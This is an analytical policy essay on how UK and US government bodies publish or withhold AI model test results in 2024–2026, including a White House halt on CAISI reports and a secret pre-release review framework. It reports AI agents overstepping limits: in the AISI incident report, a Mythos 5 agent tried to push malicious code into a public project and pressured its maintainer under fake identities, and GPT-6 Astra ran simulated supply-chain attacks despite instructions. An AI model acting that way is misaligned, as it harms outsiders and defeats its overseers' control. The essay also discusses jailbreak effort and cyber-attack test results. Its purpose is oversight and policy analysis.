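Using colour names instead of product names mattered most for the result that customers could have used. Green complied with up to 28% of AISI's private harmful questions when nobody had tried to trick it, while most of the other models rarely complied. A school choosing a chatbot would have wanted to know which product Green was.

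AISI did not say why it hid the names. Safety is not a convincing reason, because the models were already on sale and anyone could have found Green's weak refusals by asking it a few harmful questions. A likelier reason is that AISI was trying to persuade the same few companies to let it test their unreleased models. That month AISI said only that it would "share more in due course" about its tests of unreleased models.

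Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* quoted Hogarth as saying that this was the first time "we've been able to share some details" with the public. The results covered five models, but in October 2024 AISI wrote that it had reported results for four, perhaps because only four appear in the safeguards results.

### Two years of tests in one set of charts

AISI's list of posts shows no report devoted to a named commercial model for eleven months after the joint report on o1 in December 2024. AISI published plenty of research on testing methods in that time, and some of those papers may include scores for named models. Then, on 26 November 2025, it described tests of whether three Anthropic models would act against their users' intentions. One was a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had launched two days earlier.

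The *Frontier AI Trends Report* followed on 18 December. It covers more than 30 systems, but the AI Security Institute pooled the results and stated, "We do not label specific models or companies." Most charts show the best score any model had achieved by a given date.

Pooling allowed the institute to publish British biology results, which it had kept out of the joint reports a year earlier. On open-ended biology questions, PhD-level experts scored 38% and the best model scored about 60% higher, which probably means about 61%. Every frontier model the institute was then testing beat the experts at working out why an experiment had failed. In another study, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those with AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable one, compared with those with only the internet.

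That last figure is hard to interpret because the institute published the odds ratio without the success rates behind it. If 1% of the internet group had succeeded, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that under 5% succeeded with AI. If 30% had succeeded, it would mean that about two-thirds did with AI. A health official would prepare very differently for those two cases, and publishing the percentages would not have helped anyone write a protocol.

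Pooling also made it easier for the government to oversell a result. The institute found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two unnamed models, from 10 minutes of expert work to more than seven hours. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called this an "improvement" between "model generations", which sounds like one company getting better at protecting its models. But the institute did not say that the two models came from the same company, and it stressed that protection varied widely between companies, even among recent releases. Part of the gap may therefore exist because one developer was more careful than the other, but readers cannot tell without the models' names.

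The department also promised that the report would become "a regular publication". AISI's list had no second edition by 26 October 2026, although an annual one would not have been due until December.

### The named reports of 2026

In 2026 the institute began publishing results for named models much more often. The table lists its main reports on closed American models.

| Published | Subject | Models named | Timing | Developer's part |
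|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Cyber | Claude Mythos Preview | Tested before launch, published after the announcement | Anthropic gave early access |
| About 1 May | Cyber | GPT-5.5 | Tested before launch, published at about the time of release | OpenAI gave early access |
| May | Cyber trends | Newer Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 | After both models' announcements | Anthropic supplied the newer version |
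| August | Incident during testing | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | After release | Both companies helped to investigate |
| 28 September | Behaviour outside permitted limits | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 | Astra tested before launch, results published 25 days after it | OpenAI gave early access |
| 1 December | Cyber | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra tested before launch, results published two weeks after it | OpenAI gave early access |

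In none of these cases did the public get the results before the company announced or released the model.

The first was AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. No model could solve any of these tasks before April 2025. AISI cautioned that the network was undefended and that setting off alarms carried no penalty.

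A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in six of ten attempts. The rise from three to six could easily be luck, since each version had only ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that attack before, so this is better evidence of progress. A report on a named model can evidently go out of date in weeks, even if the name stays the same.

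The May post also reports that GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, while OpenAI's system card reports one completion. The post does not explain the difference, but AISI may have tested a later version of the model.

Results are more useful to other researchers when they name the models tested. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute concluded from the GPT-5.5 results that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. A chart that pooled results without naming the models would not have shown whether one company or two had reached that level. Published results also help outsiders judge a developer's claims. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gathered the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* to see whether Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities.

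AISI also publishes work on how models behave when nobody is misusing them. On 27 April 2026 it released an update on tests it did with Anthropic to see whether models would sabotage AI safety research. AISI lists the update as covering its methods for "recent frontier models".

AISI's *Incident Report*, from August, is partly about the institute's own mistakes. Staff ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, giving them live internet access and switching off the developers' cyber filters. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

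In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the runs, and OpenAI wrote that one of Sol's two actions had not worked.

The institute admitted that it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, had not monitored the exercise live, and had set up some runs so badly that the task looked impossible within the rules. These admissions are awkward for a safety-testing body, but their detail is more impressive than the decision to disclose them, because the story would probably have come out anyway. Some of the activity had taken place in public, and the institute had to tell the software platform GitHub and the users involved.

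AISI's summary does not name the other five models, which took none of these actions in their 44 runs. Their names would have helped readers judge whether the five were better behaved than Mythos 5 or just less capable.

The September report tested for the same kind of behaviour in a simulation, and is the source of the 29.2% attack rate for GPT-6 Astra and the 6.3% rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 completed no such attacks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI thought it "possible" that Astra would try the same thing outside a simulation. The institute used its early access to show that OpenAI's new flagship did worse than two earlier models, a comparison it would have left out if it only wanted to keep its partners happy.

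By December the institute had built a harder simulated network, called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the network took five months to build and that staff had predicted no model released in 2026 would get through it. Mathur wrote in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

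The institute published the test's weaknesses along with the scores. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several, including the lack of human defenders and a configuration error that gave the models a better starting position than staff intended. AISI deserves credit for reporting the error, since a hostile reader could use it to dismiss the whole result.

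### What stays unpublished

All the institute's 2026 reports on what a named frontier model can do are about hacking or software. It lists two biology posts from 26 October 2026, one about protecting specialised biological models and the other about whether coding agents can rebuild published biology tools. Neither covers how much a particular chatbot would help someone make a weapon. The institute has the material for such a report, since it has tested frontier models in biology and chemistry from the beginning.

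AISI has also never published a full list of the models it has tested. The Trends Report covered more than 30 systems, but by then at most five closed models had been the main subject of a named AISI report. These were the two in the joint reports and the three Anthropic models of November 2025.

No title or summary on AISI's list, which runs to late October 2026, announces results for a Gemini model, although Google is one of the institute's oldest testing partners. Google may have refused permission, or AISI may have preferred to write about models that set records. The pooled charts presumably include Gemini results, but a customer comparing Gemini with ChatGPT and Claude can't pick them out. The list also has no report on an xAI model, but it is unclear whether the institute has tested one before release.

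The institute publishes some results late. In December 2025 it said publicly that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. In February 2026 it privately revised that to 4.7 months, but it appears not to have published the new figure until a post in May. Over a year, the revised rate makes tasks almost six times as long, rather than nearly three times. For about three months, any company planning its defences from the published figure was relying on an estimate the institute had already revised.

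Ministers can see results before the public does. TRT Haber, the Turkish state broadcaster, reported in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that the prime minister had the Zero Energy findings before he gave a speech on controlling AI on 30 November, the day before publication. The two weeks in which customers could already buy the model matter more than this day's notice.

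### Why keep the tests secret?

The institute has a good reason to hide its test questions. Developers train models on so much text from the internet that a model may have seen the answers to any test that has been online for a while. A developer could also deliberately train a model on the questions to make it look more capable, or train it to refuse or fail them to make it look less dangerous. In each case, the score is no longer a good guide to what the model can do elsewhere.

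Private questions also let testers check whether models have memorised the answers to public ones. In May 2024 AISI used 95 public hacking challenges and wrote ten of its own. The models did about equally well on both, so they had probably not just memorised the public answers. AISI could not have made that check if it had published its own challenges first. Replacing a test is also slow and expensive, as the five months spent on Zero Energy show.

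But this argument justifies withholding only the questions, the answers and the detailed records of each attempt. Nobody can train a model on the fact that Mythos Preview scored 73%. A developer might learn something by submitting successive versions of a model and comparing the scores, but AISI already sends developers detailed findings on their own models. Developers have the best opportunity to tune a model to the test, and withholding the score from the public does little to stop them.

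A stronger reason for secrecy is that some details could help people cause harm, especially in biology, as with the findings missing from the joint reports. Even a score published without those details could help an attacker choose a model, if scores differed a lot between models.

The institute's pooled results suggest that this risk is small for scientific ability. By late 2025, every frontier model it tested had surpassed the experts at troubleshooting, so an attacker has little need for a ranking to find a capable one. The risk is greater for safeguards, because one model's took about 40 times as long to break as another's. A ranking that named the models would show attackers which was weakest, and the developer of an open-weight model could not fix copies already downloaded.

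The institute's choice of which results to publish by model name looks almost the reverse of what this reasoning would recommend. It reported how easily it got past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards in 2024, but has kept each model's biology scores private. Some of those scores may be classified, since AISI said in 2024 that it was working with government experts on the capabilities most relevant to national security. That would not explain its silence about the ordinary science questions in the same testing programme.

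Publishing test results is also more obviously useful for cyber than for virology. When AISI released the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre told businesses to fix weaknesses within hours and take old systems offline, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported. A business can act on that advice the same week. Ordinary people can do much less about a model that is good at virology, though hospitals, companies that sell synthetic DNA and members of Parliament can take some action.

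The institute has already tried most of the options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Trends pooled across companies are safe to publish and show how fast the technology is moving, but better results from other companies obscure those of the worst. Replacing product names with colours shows how much products differ but doesn't tell buyers which to avoid. Summaries without tasks or numbers protect the test completely, but readers must then rely on a few words chosen by the agency or the developer, such as CAISI's finding of no "broad increase" in GPT-5.5's biology abilities.

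For capabilities, the best compromise is usually to publish each named model's score but not the test tasks. In biology, once a model is on sale, AISI could publish the model's score on AISI's general science questions next to the expert average. It could keep the questions private, along with anything closer to weapons work. For safeguards, it could publish how long its experts took to get past them, after allowing time for repairs. If an open-weight model cannot be repaired, a general warning would be safer than a ranking.

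## The June 2026 order to stop American public reports

In the spring of 2026 the British institute began publishing regular results on named American models. In June, according to press reports, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing any of its assessments. This instruction is separate from Executive Order 14409, a public document that President Trump had signed a week earlier and that does not stop CAISI from publishing. The text of the instruction does not appear to be public, and almost everything outsiders know about it comes from one newspaper story.

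### What the executive order provides

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and the full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of the order concerns defending government computers. Section 3, on frontier models, gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold for a covered frontier model and design the voluntary framework.

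The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead this work. The commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* does not list the Commerce Department among the bodies responsible for the benchmarking and the framework.

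The order tells the agencies to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, and readers disagree about what he is supposed to determine. Senator Budd's office took it to mean that he decides when sharing is appropriate. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) interprets it to mean that he decides what counts as a covered model. The second reading fits the wording better, because the threshold for a covered model is the only thing that passage asks the agencies to "determine". If that reading is right, the order doesn't specify who decides about sharing, though the director would surely have a strong say over classified assessments.

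On either reading, the sentence is about developers and researchers, and the order contains no rule about publication. The classified process also covers only cyber capabilities, so CAISI's work on biology, chemistry and software engineering falls outside it. Section 5 preserves government departments' existing legal powers. An instruction to stop publishing all assessments would therefore go well beyond the order. White House officials may not need a legal basis to ask a Commerce Department office to hold back its reports, but they could not claim that the order required it.

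### The instruction to CAISI

The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 9 June, and Hindustan Times republished the full article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, the Journal reported that several officials, including White House National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the executive order. CAISI was still testing models internally and working with other agencies.

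In the story, the White House neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. A spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. Later accounts do little to confirm it. Senator Budd's letter of 26 June refers to "reports" of the instruction and cites the Journal. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing, but did not mention an instruction.

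None of the people the Journal quoted or cited gave a security reason for the halt. Some officials saw it as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation. Others were upset with him because they thought the executive order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A dispute over who controls evaluation does not rule out a sincere security concern, since an official who believes that test results are dangerous will want to control them.

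One detail does suggest that the order was about bureaucratic territory. According to the Journal's sources, White House officials had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement named no tested model and gave no scores, and the trade press had already covered it, so removing it could hardly have kept anything from a foreign intelligence service.

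The developers do not seem to have asked for the halt. OpenAI and other companies had talked to officials about preserving CAISI's power, and OpenAI publicly called for the office to get more resources and responsibilities. This is limited evidence, because a company can want a friendly civilian agency to test its models without wanting the results published.

The instruction may stay private for a long time. In November, Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents about the voluntary framework, even after an agreement that followed a freedom of information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

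### How far the halt reached

The Journal wrote of "public reports" and "model assessments" without distinguishing American models from foreign ones. Read literally, those terms cover everything CAISI might publish about any model. What NIST published over the following months was quite different from what that reading would suggest.

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Results for a Chinese model, with scores for named American models |
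| 23 July | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 | Results for a Chinese model, with averages for unnamed American models |
| 24 July | Road map for a public testing platform | Plans for a leaderboard, from a different part of NIST |
| By mid-November | Guidance on incidents during training and testing | Good practice, no model results |
| 24 November | Draft guidance on measuring uplift | Methods, no report on a specific model |
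| By late November | Report on GLM-5.3 | Results for a Chinese model |

CAISI published the GLM-5.2 assessment 38 days after the Journal's story, when the agencies still had two weeks to set up the classified process. Either the halt never covered Chinese models, officials made an exception, or they lifted the halt sooner than the Journal's sources expected. An exception would have made sense, because Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results.

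The halt is not apparent from the publication dates alone. CAISI published three reports on specific models in the 17 months before the executive order and three more in the six months after it. It had often gone longer than 38 days without publishing one.

The order also cannot be why the reports first stopped, since CAISI had published none devoted to an American model since December 2024. It may have prolonged that gap or stopped a report that was nearly ready, but there is no public evidence that CAISI was preparing one.

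Some American results came out after the halt. The Journal had named Anthropic's Mythos as the kind of model that had disrupted the administration's hands-off policy. Five weeks later, CAISI published Mythos Preview's scores on two hacking benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 appendix. If any American scores were too sensitive to publish, these should have been among them.

Six days later, NIST left the strongest American models unnamed in the Kimi K3 assessment, possibly because officials had objected to the earlier appendix. The British institute's part in the report is a less likely reason, since the institute had named Mythos Preview in its own work.

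Guidance on methods was evidently allowed by November. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the renamed CAISI asked for public comments by 22 February on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model. The Journal had described a halt to model assessments, so the order may never have covered such guidance.

It is harder to tell whether the halt has ended. The Journal's sources tied it to implementing the executive order, and the White House had finished the framework by early August. But the order requires agencies to "develop and maintain" the classified process, so implementation could continue indefinitely. No official appears to have announced that CAISI may publish freely again. CAISI can probably publish on Chinese models and on methods, but would probably need permission for a report devoted to an American model,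 and it seems nobody has given that permission or perhaps even asked for it.

### NIST's public testing platform

In the same week as the Kimi K3 assessment, NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that publishes results by model name. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs it, not CAISI. Developers volunteer their models, and other organisations supply data that has never been public and a task to perform on it. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment so that no developer can train a model on the answers.

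NIST (2026) promises a public leaderboard showing each eligible model's name, the dataset and task used to test it, and its scores with a measure of their uncertainty. NIST started with three tests and results from one model, and hopes eventually to have hundreds of tasks. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* lists the first three subjects as quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures used in quantum computing research), genomics data and events in videos. According to NIST, all three initially involve image analysis.

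None of this replaces what CAISI withholds. A hospital or a senator worried about hacking or biological weapons can't learn about those risks from a model's score on pictures of quantum dots. Entry is also voluntary, and developers can see what the tests cover before they decide.

The platform still shows that NIST has worked out how to protect a test while reporting its result. NIST plans to publish named scores even though it treats the models and data it receives as controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. It could apply the same arrangement to at least some of CAISI's tests, though officials might want to delay or round hacking scores because they are more sensitive than image analysis scores.

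### The security case for secrecy

The administration has not published a defence of the halt, but its reasoning about a related decision gives a fair idea of how it would defend it. In September a senior official explained why Cairncross's office wanted American tests of new models to come before British ones. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got access, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, which relayed a report by Politico.

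The same argument applies to publication. Suppose CAISI finds that a new model can break into a type of system that thousands of hospitals and water companies use. If CAISI publishes the finding immediately, attackers and defenders learn of the danger on the same day. Defenders then have to repair every system, while an attacker needs to find only one unrepaired system. A few months of silence would give defenders a head start if someone in government used the time to warn them. The executive order creates a clearinghouse that could do this, through which the Treasury, other agencies and industry coordinate how they find software weaknesses and distribute repairs.

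A report could also help a foreign government decide which model to steal. Companies all claim that their latest model is the best, so an official ranking by testers with special access would be useful to a thief. A report on safeguards could show an attacker which filters fail and under what kind of pressure. Senator Budd, who wanted CAISI to keep publishing, accepted that foreign theft of American technology and attacks on American models were real risks.

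The NSA may know of weaknesses in widely used software that its makers have not found. If the agency builds classified tests around them, a description of a test could reveal the weakness, and a score could show how easily American agencies can now exploit it.

Reports that are harmless individually may be harmful together, so showing that a single score does no harm is not enough. The US defence department has used this argument to restrict its test results. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the office that reviews new weapons removed all its public reports from its website, leaving them available only to people with a department-issued access card. An official told Federal News Network that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American military vulnerabilities from the reports. Two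 years of reports on AI safeguards could similarly show which kinds of attack keep working and how long each company takes to stop them.

### Replies to the security case

These arguments are strongest for a model that the public cannot use. A foreign intelligence service cannot easily test an unreleased model, so it would learn something new from CAISI's findings. Once the model is on sale, the same service can open an account under a false name and run its own tests. CAISI can still learn more than a customer can, because developers switch off filters for it. That is a reason to withhold what it learned with the filters off, but a poor one for withholding its other findings.

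Much of the sensitive information was already public. By June 2026 the British institute had published Mythos Preview's success rate on expert hacking tasks, and OpenAI had published British cyber scores for GPT-5.5. Developers also advertise such abilities. An adversary deciding which model to steal could therefore choose reasonably well without CAISI's reports. But without them, the American public loses the account of these models that is least influenced by marketing.

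Publishing scores without methods, as the British institute does for its private cyber tests, would deal with several of the dangers. It would not satisfy an official who thinks the score itself is sensitive, as it could be for a test built around undisclosed weaknesses. That worry seems far-fetched for CAISI's ordinary benchmarks, some of which outsiders designed and anyone can download.

The Kimi K3 assessment is the hardest fact to reconcile with a security justification for the halt. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the two governments judged K3 able to attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once someone had directed it and given it network access. On average, it got six steps further through the simulated attack than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in cyber. The Decoder's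 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that K3's safeguards did not block the development of attacks and that the model helped without objecting. These findings would help a criminal looking for a tool to choose K3, and its developer cannot repair downloaded copies.

There are two good reasons to publish that report anyway: criminals can try the model themselves, and businesses need the warning more than attackers do. Both apply equally to American models on sale, which their developers can also repair. An official could reply that a flaw in ChatGPT or Claude would expose more American companies and agencies than a flaw in K3. That would justify describing the flaw only after it is repaired.

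Secrecy also makes testers' mistakes harder to catch. If a classified test contains an error like the contradictory scores in the o1 report, only people with clearance can spot it, and some of them will have worked on the test. Analysts told the Journal that CAISI would probably stop sharing findings with outside researchers if the security agencies took more control. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that the administration's focus on national security was drawing attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Hardly any of the security arguments for secrecy apply to findings about those risks.

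Critics of the Pentagon's decision suspected that security was a pretext. The department had cut the weapons-testing office's staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%, and later proposed a defence budget of $1.5 trillion. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, called the sequence "suspicious" and said Congress would have much less information when deciding what to buy. Nobody has shown a comparable motive in CAISI's case. But the law requires the weapons office to publish its annual reports to Congress, so legislators could at least point to a broken rule, whereas CAISI appears to have no such duty.

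### A halt compared with case-by-case decisions

Withholding material case by case requires someone to read each finding, decide what harm it could do and remove as little as possible. The two institutes did roughly this with the British biology findings in 2024, and readers could at least see that material was missing and ask about it. A legislator with the right clearance could have compared the missing pages with any reason officials gave for removing them.

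A blanket halt lets officials withhold test results without reading them. It covers a mathematics score as well as a working attack on hospital software, although only the attack could hurt anyone. Officials do not need a specific reason to withhold each result, so outsiders cannot check whether withholding it is justified.

A halt has some advantages. Officials can impose it in a day, and they cannot take back a report once a foreign government has copied it. A pause of a few weeks was a reasonable precaution in June 2026, while the agencies were still deciding what to classify. Withholding only some reports can also give readers a hint about which models had the most alarming results, and a halt avoids this.

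Only a short halt with a known end has those advantages. As far as the public can tell, this one had no end date, and officials never announced its scope. Delay is also unusually harmful for AI test results, because developers may replace a model before a six-month delay is over. A halt that officials consider temporary can therefore keep a model's results from the public for as long as most people are using the model.

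CAISI's choice of reports since July looks like neither a blanket halt nor case-by-case review. If someone were judging each finding by the harm it could do, at least a few harmless American results should have qualified for their own report. GPT-5.5's skill at rewriting programs in another language was harmless enough to publish in July, but it appeared in a report about GLM-5.2.

Cairncross's office could clear up much of the confusion by stating what the instruction covers and whether it is still in force. A few sentences would be enough, and an adversary would learn nothing about any model from them.

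## The unpublished American framework for reviewing new models

Cairncross's office has also refused to make public the voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Executive Order 14409, leaks to reporters, and a list of withheld records that the government produced in a lawsuit.

### What outsiders know about the framework

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the government can have access for up to 30 days before release, and selected "trusted partners" also get the model early. The document is supposed to set confidentiality and nondisclosure terms for the government's access, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It may therefore contain the kind of rule about what can be published that outsiders have never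 seen in CAISI's own agreements.

On 3 August 2026 a White House official told Axios that the framework had been complete by the 1 August deadline. The order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold for a covered model, but not the framework. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

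The next day, representatives of more than ten American companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went through the document at the White House, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to the arrangement. But *Baffling* (Forlini, 2026) calls the text a "current draft", so officials may have changed it afterwards.

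Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the framework based on accounts from people briefed on the meeting. It covers only closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, which involves officials from several parts of the administration, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to the release version, which is sensible because the 2024 test of an early o1 showed that results from an unfinished model are hard to interpret.

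None of these accounts mentions a duty to publish. As far as outsiders can tell, neither the government nor the company has to release a result or even confirm that a review took place. A developer might still describe a review in its system card if the nondisclosure terms allow it.

The White House has disclosed more about a separate accord on companies' internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the White House named six companies that had signed and gave deadlines for their commitments, including hiring an external auditor by the end of the year. It has published no similar list or timetable for the framework.

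### Limits on new models in 2026

The administration began limiting who could use new models before it had finished the framework. In the spring, Anthropic had shared Mythos Preview with 50 organisations and wanted to add 70 more. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reported that the White House opposed the plan, citing national security. The White House also cited doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government, a concern unrelated to how dangerous the model was.

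The next intervention came on 12 June, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, sent Anthropic a directive about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and public access to both models stopped worldwide, according to the *Complaint* (2026) by Protect Democracy, an American non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government. Protect Democracy alleges that the government had never before used this export-control power to restrict access to an AI model.

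Protect Democracy wrote that the directive "resulted in" the suspension, so BIS may have ordered something narrower. Export controls normally restrict supply to foreigners, and Anthropic may have been unable to separate foreign users from American ones in ninety minutes. Trusted partners designated by government agencies were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. BIS lifted all the controls on 30 June.

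OpenAI's case involved no public order. Gao reported that in late June the company limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners at the government's request, and that officials had to approve each partner. In the complaint, Protect Democracy alleged a private agreement "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove. The limits are better established than the agreement, because CNBC reported them on 26 June, as Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) notes.

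No government test result that would justify any of these limits appears to be public. BIS and CAISI belong to the same department, so BIS could easily have seen any results CAISI had on Mythos 5, but no public evidence shows that it relied on them. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 gave hacking scores for Mythos Preview but not for the two models BIS had restricted. The British report on unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out in August, after BIS had lifted its controls. Shortly before the White House meeting that month, five Democratic senators were still asking what the restrictions on Anthropic had been based on.

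The decision to lift the controls is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic may have fixed a dangerous weakness in those 18 days, or BIS may have concluded that it had initially overstated the danger. BIS may also have responded to pressure from customers, since a company called Legion LegalTech had sued the government on 23 June, apparently over the suspension. A business deciding whether to return to Fable 5 in July would have wanted to know which explanation was right.

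These cases also raise doubts about how voluntary the framework is. The order says it should not be read as creating a licensing system. But Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the arrangement to Gao as "soft compliance", in which a company cannot really refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

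Protect Democracy, a plaintiff, goes further and calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", but there is no public case of the government blocking a release under the framework itself. Still, after what happened to Anthropic in June, a developer would be reckless to assume that it could refuse a review without consequences.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy sent nearly identical freedom of information requests to Cairncross's office, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), BIS and the Treasury. It asked for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the companies involved. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse the executive order created for software weaknesses.

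The group did not ask for the classified benchmarks and thresholds, or for any test results, so even if it wins completely, the public will get only the rules of the reviews.

Protect Democracy asked for expedited processing, which moves urgent requests up the queue. Cairncross's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". That is plausible, since the Office of the National Cyber Director's *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) shows a backlog of 144 requests. The other White House office, OSTP, told the group to submit its request another way. BIS and the Treasury did not acknowledge their requests within ten days.

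On 1 September Protect Democracy sued all four in the federal district court in Washington. It asked the court to order them to finish their searches by 15 September and hand over the records by 30 September. It said the case was urgent partly because legal protections for companies that share information through GOLD EAGLE were due to expire on 30 September, and Congress had to decide whether to extend them. It also said developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months, so several could pass through the framework before an ordinary lawsuit ended.

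The White House argued that some aspects of the evaluations had to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*. This is a fair reason to keep the tests secret, but Protect Democracy had not asked for them.

By 15 September OSTP had released a first set of 132 pages, with almost everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), a well-known critic of the AI industry, published images of the first 20 pages in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. He found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions, OSTP's director Michael Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer Ethan Klein.

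The same day, Protect Democracy narrowed its request in a joint report to the court. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), Protect Democracy still sought the text of the framework, the terms that AI companies had received for GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. It no longer asked directly which developers take part in the framework, although letters to developers about their trusted partners would have revealed some of the names.

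### The answer of 30 October

Cairncross's office answered for all four bodies on 30 October. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages, and it withheld every page. Bot Mutiny, a website that covers AI incidents and lawsuits, details the letter and the accompanying index.

| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
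| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

Lawyers call such a list a Vaughn index, after a 1973 court case. The government describes each record it is withholding and gives a legal reason, so the requester can challenge the decision without seeing the record. A judge who doubts the description can read the record in private.

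Agencies must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. In its original request, Protect Democracy (2026) asked them to explain how much of each mixed document they could not release. Cairncross's office replied that it could not reasonably separate any parts for release.

The index still shows that officials were approving trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. It describes these partners as cleared for a "covered model", although the agencies had until 1 August to define that term. Either officials had already decided informally which models were covered, or they added the label when they compiled the index. The latest message dates from 17 September, so the approvals continued long after BIS lifted its controls on Anthropic.

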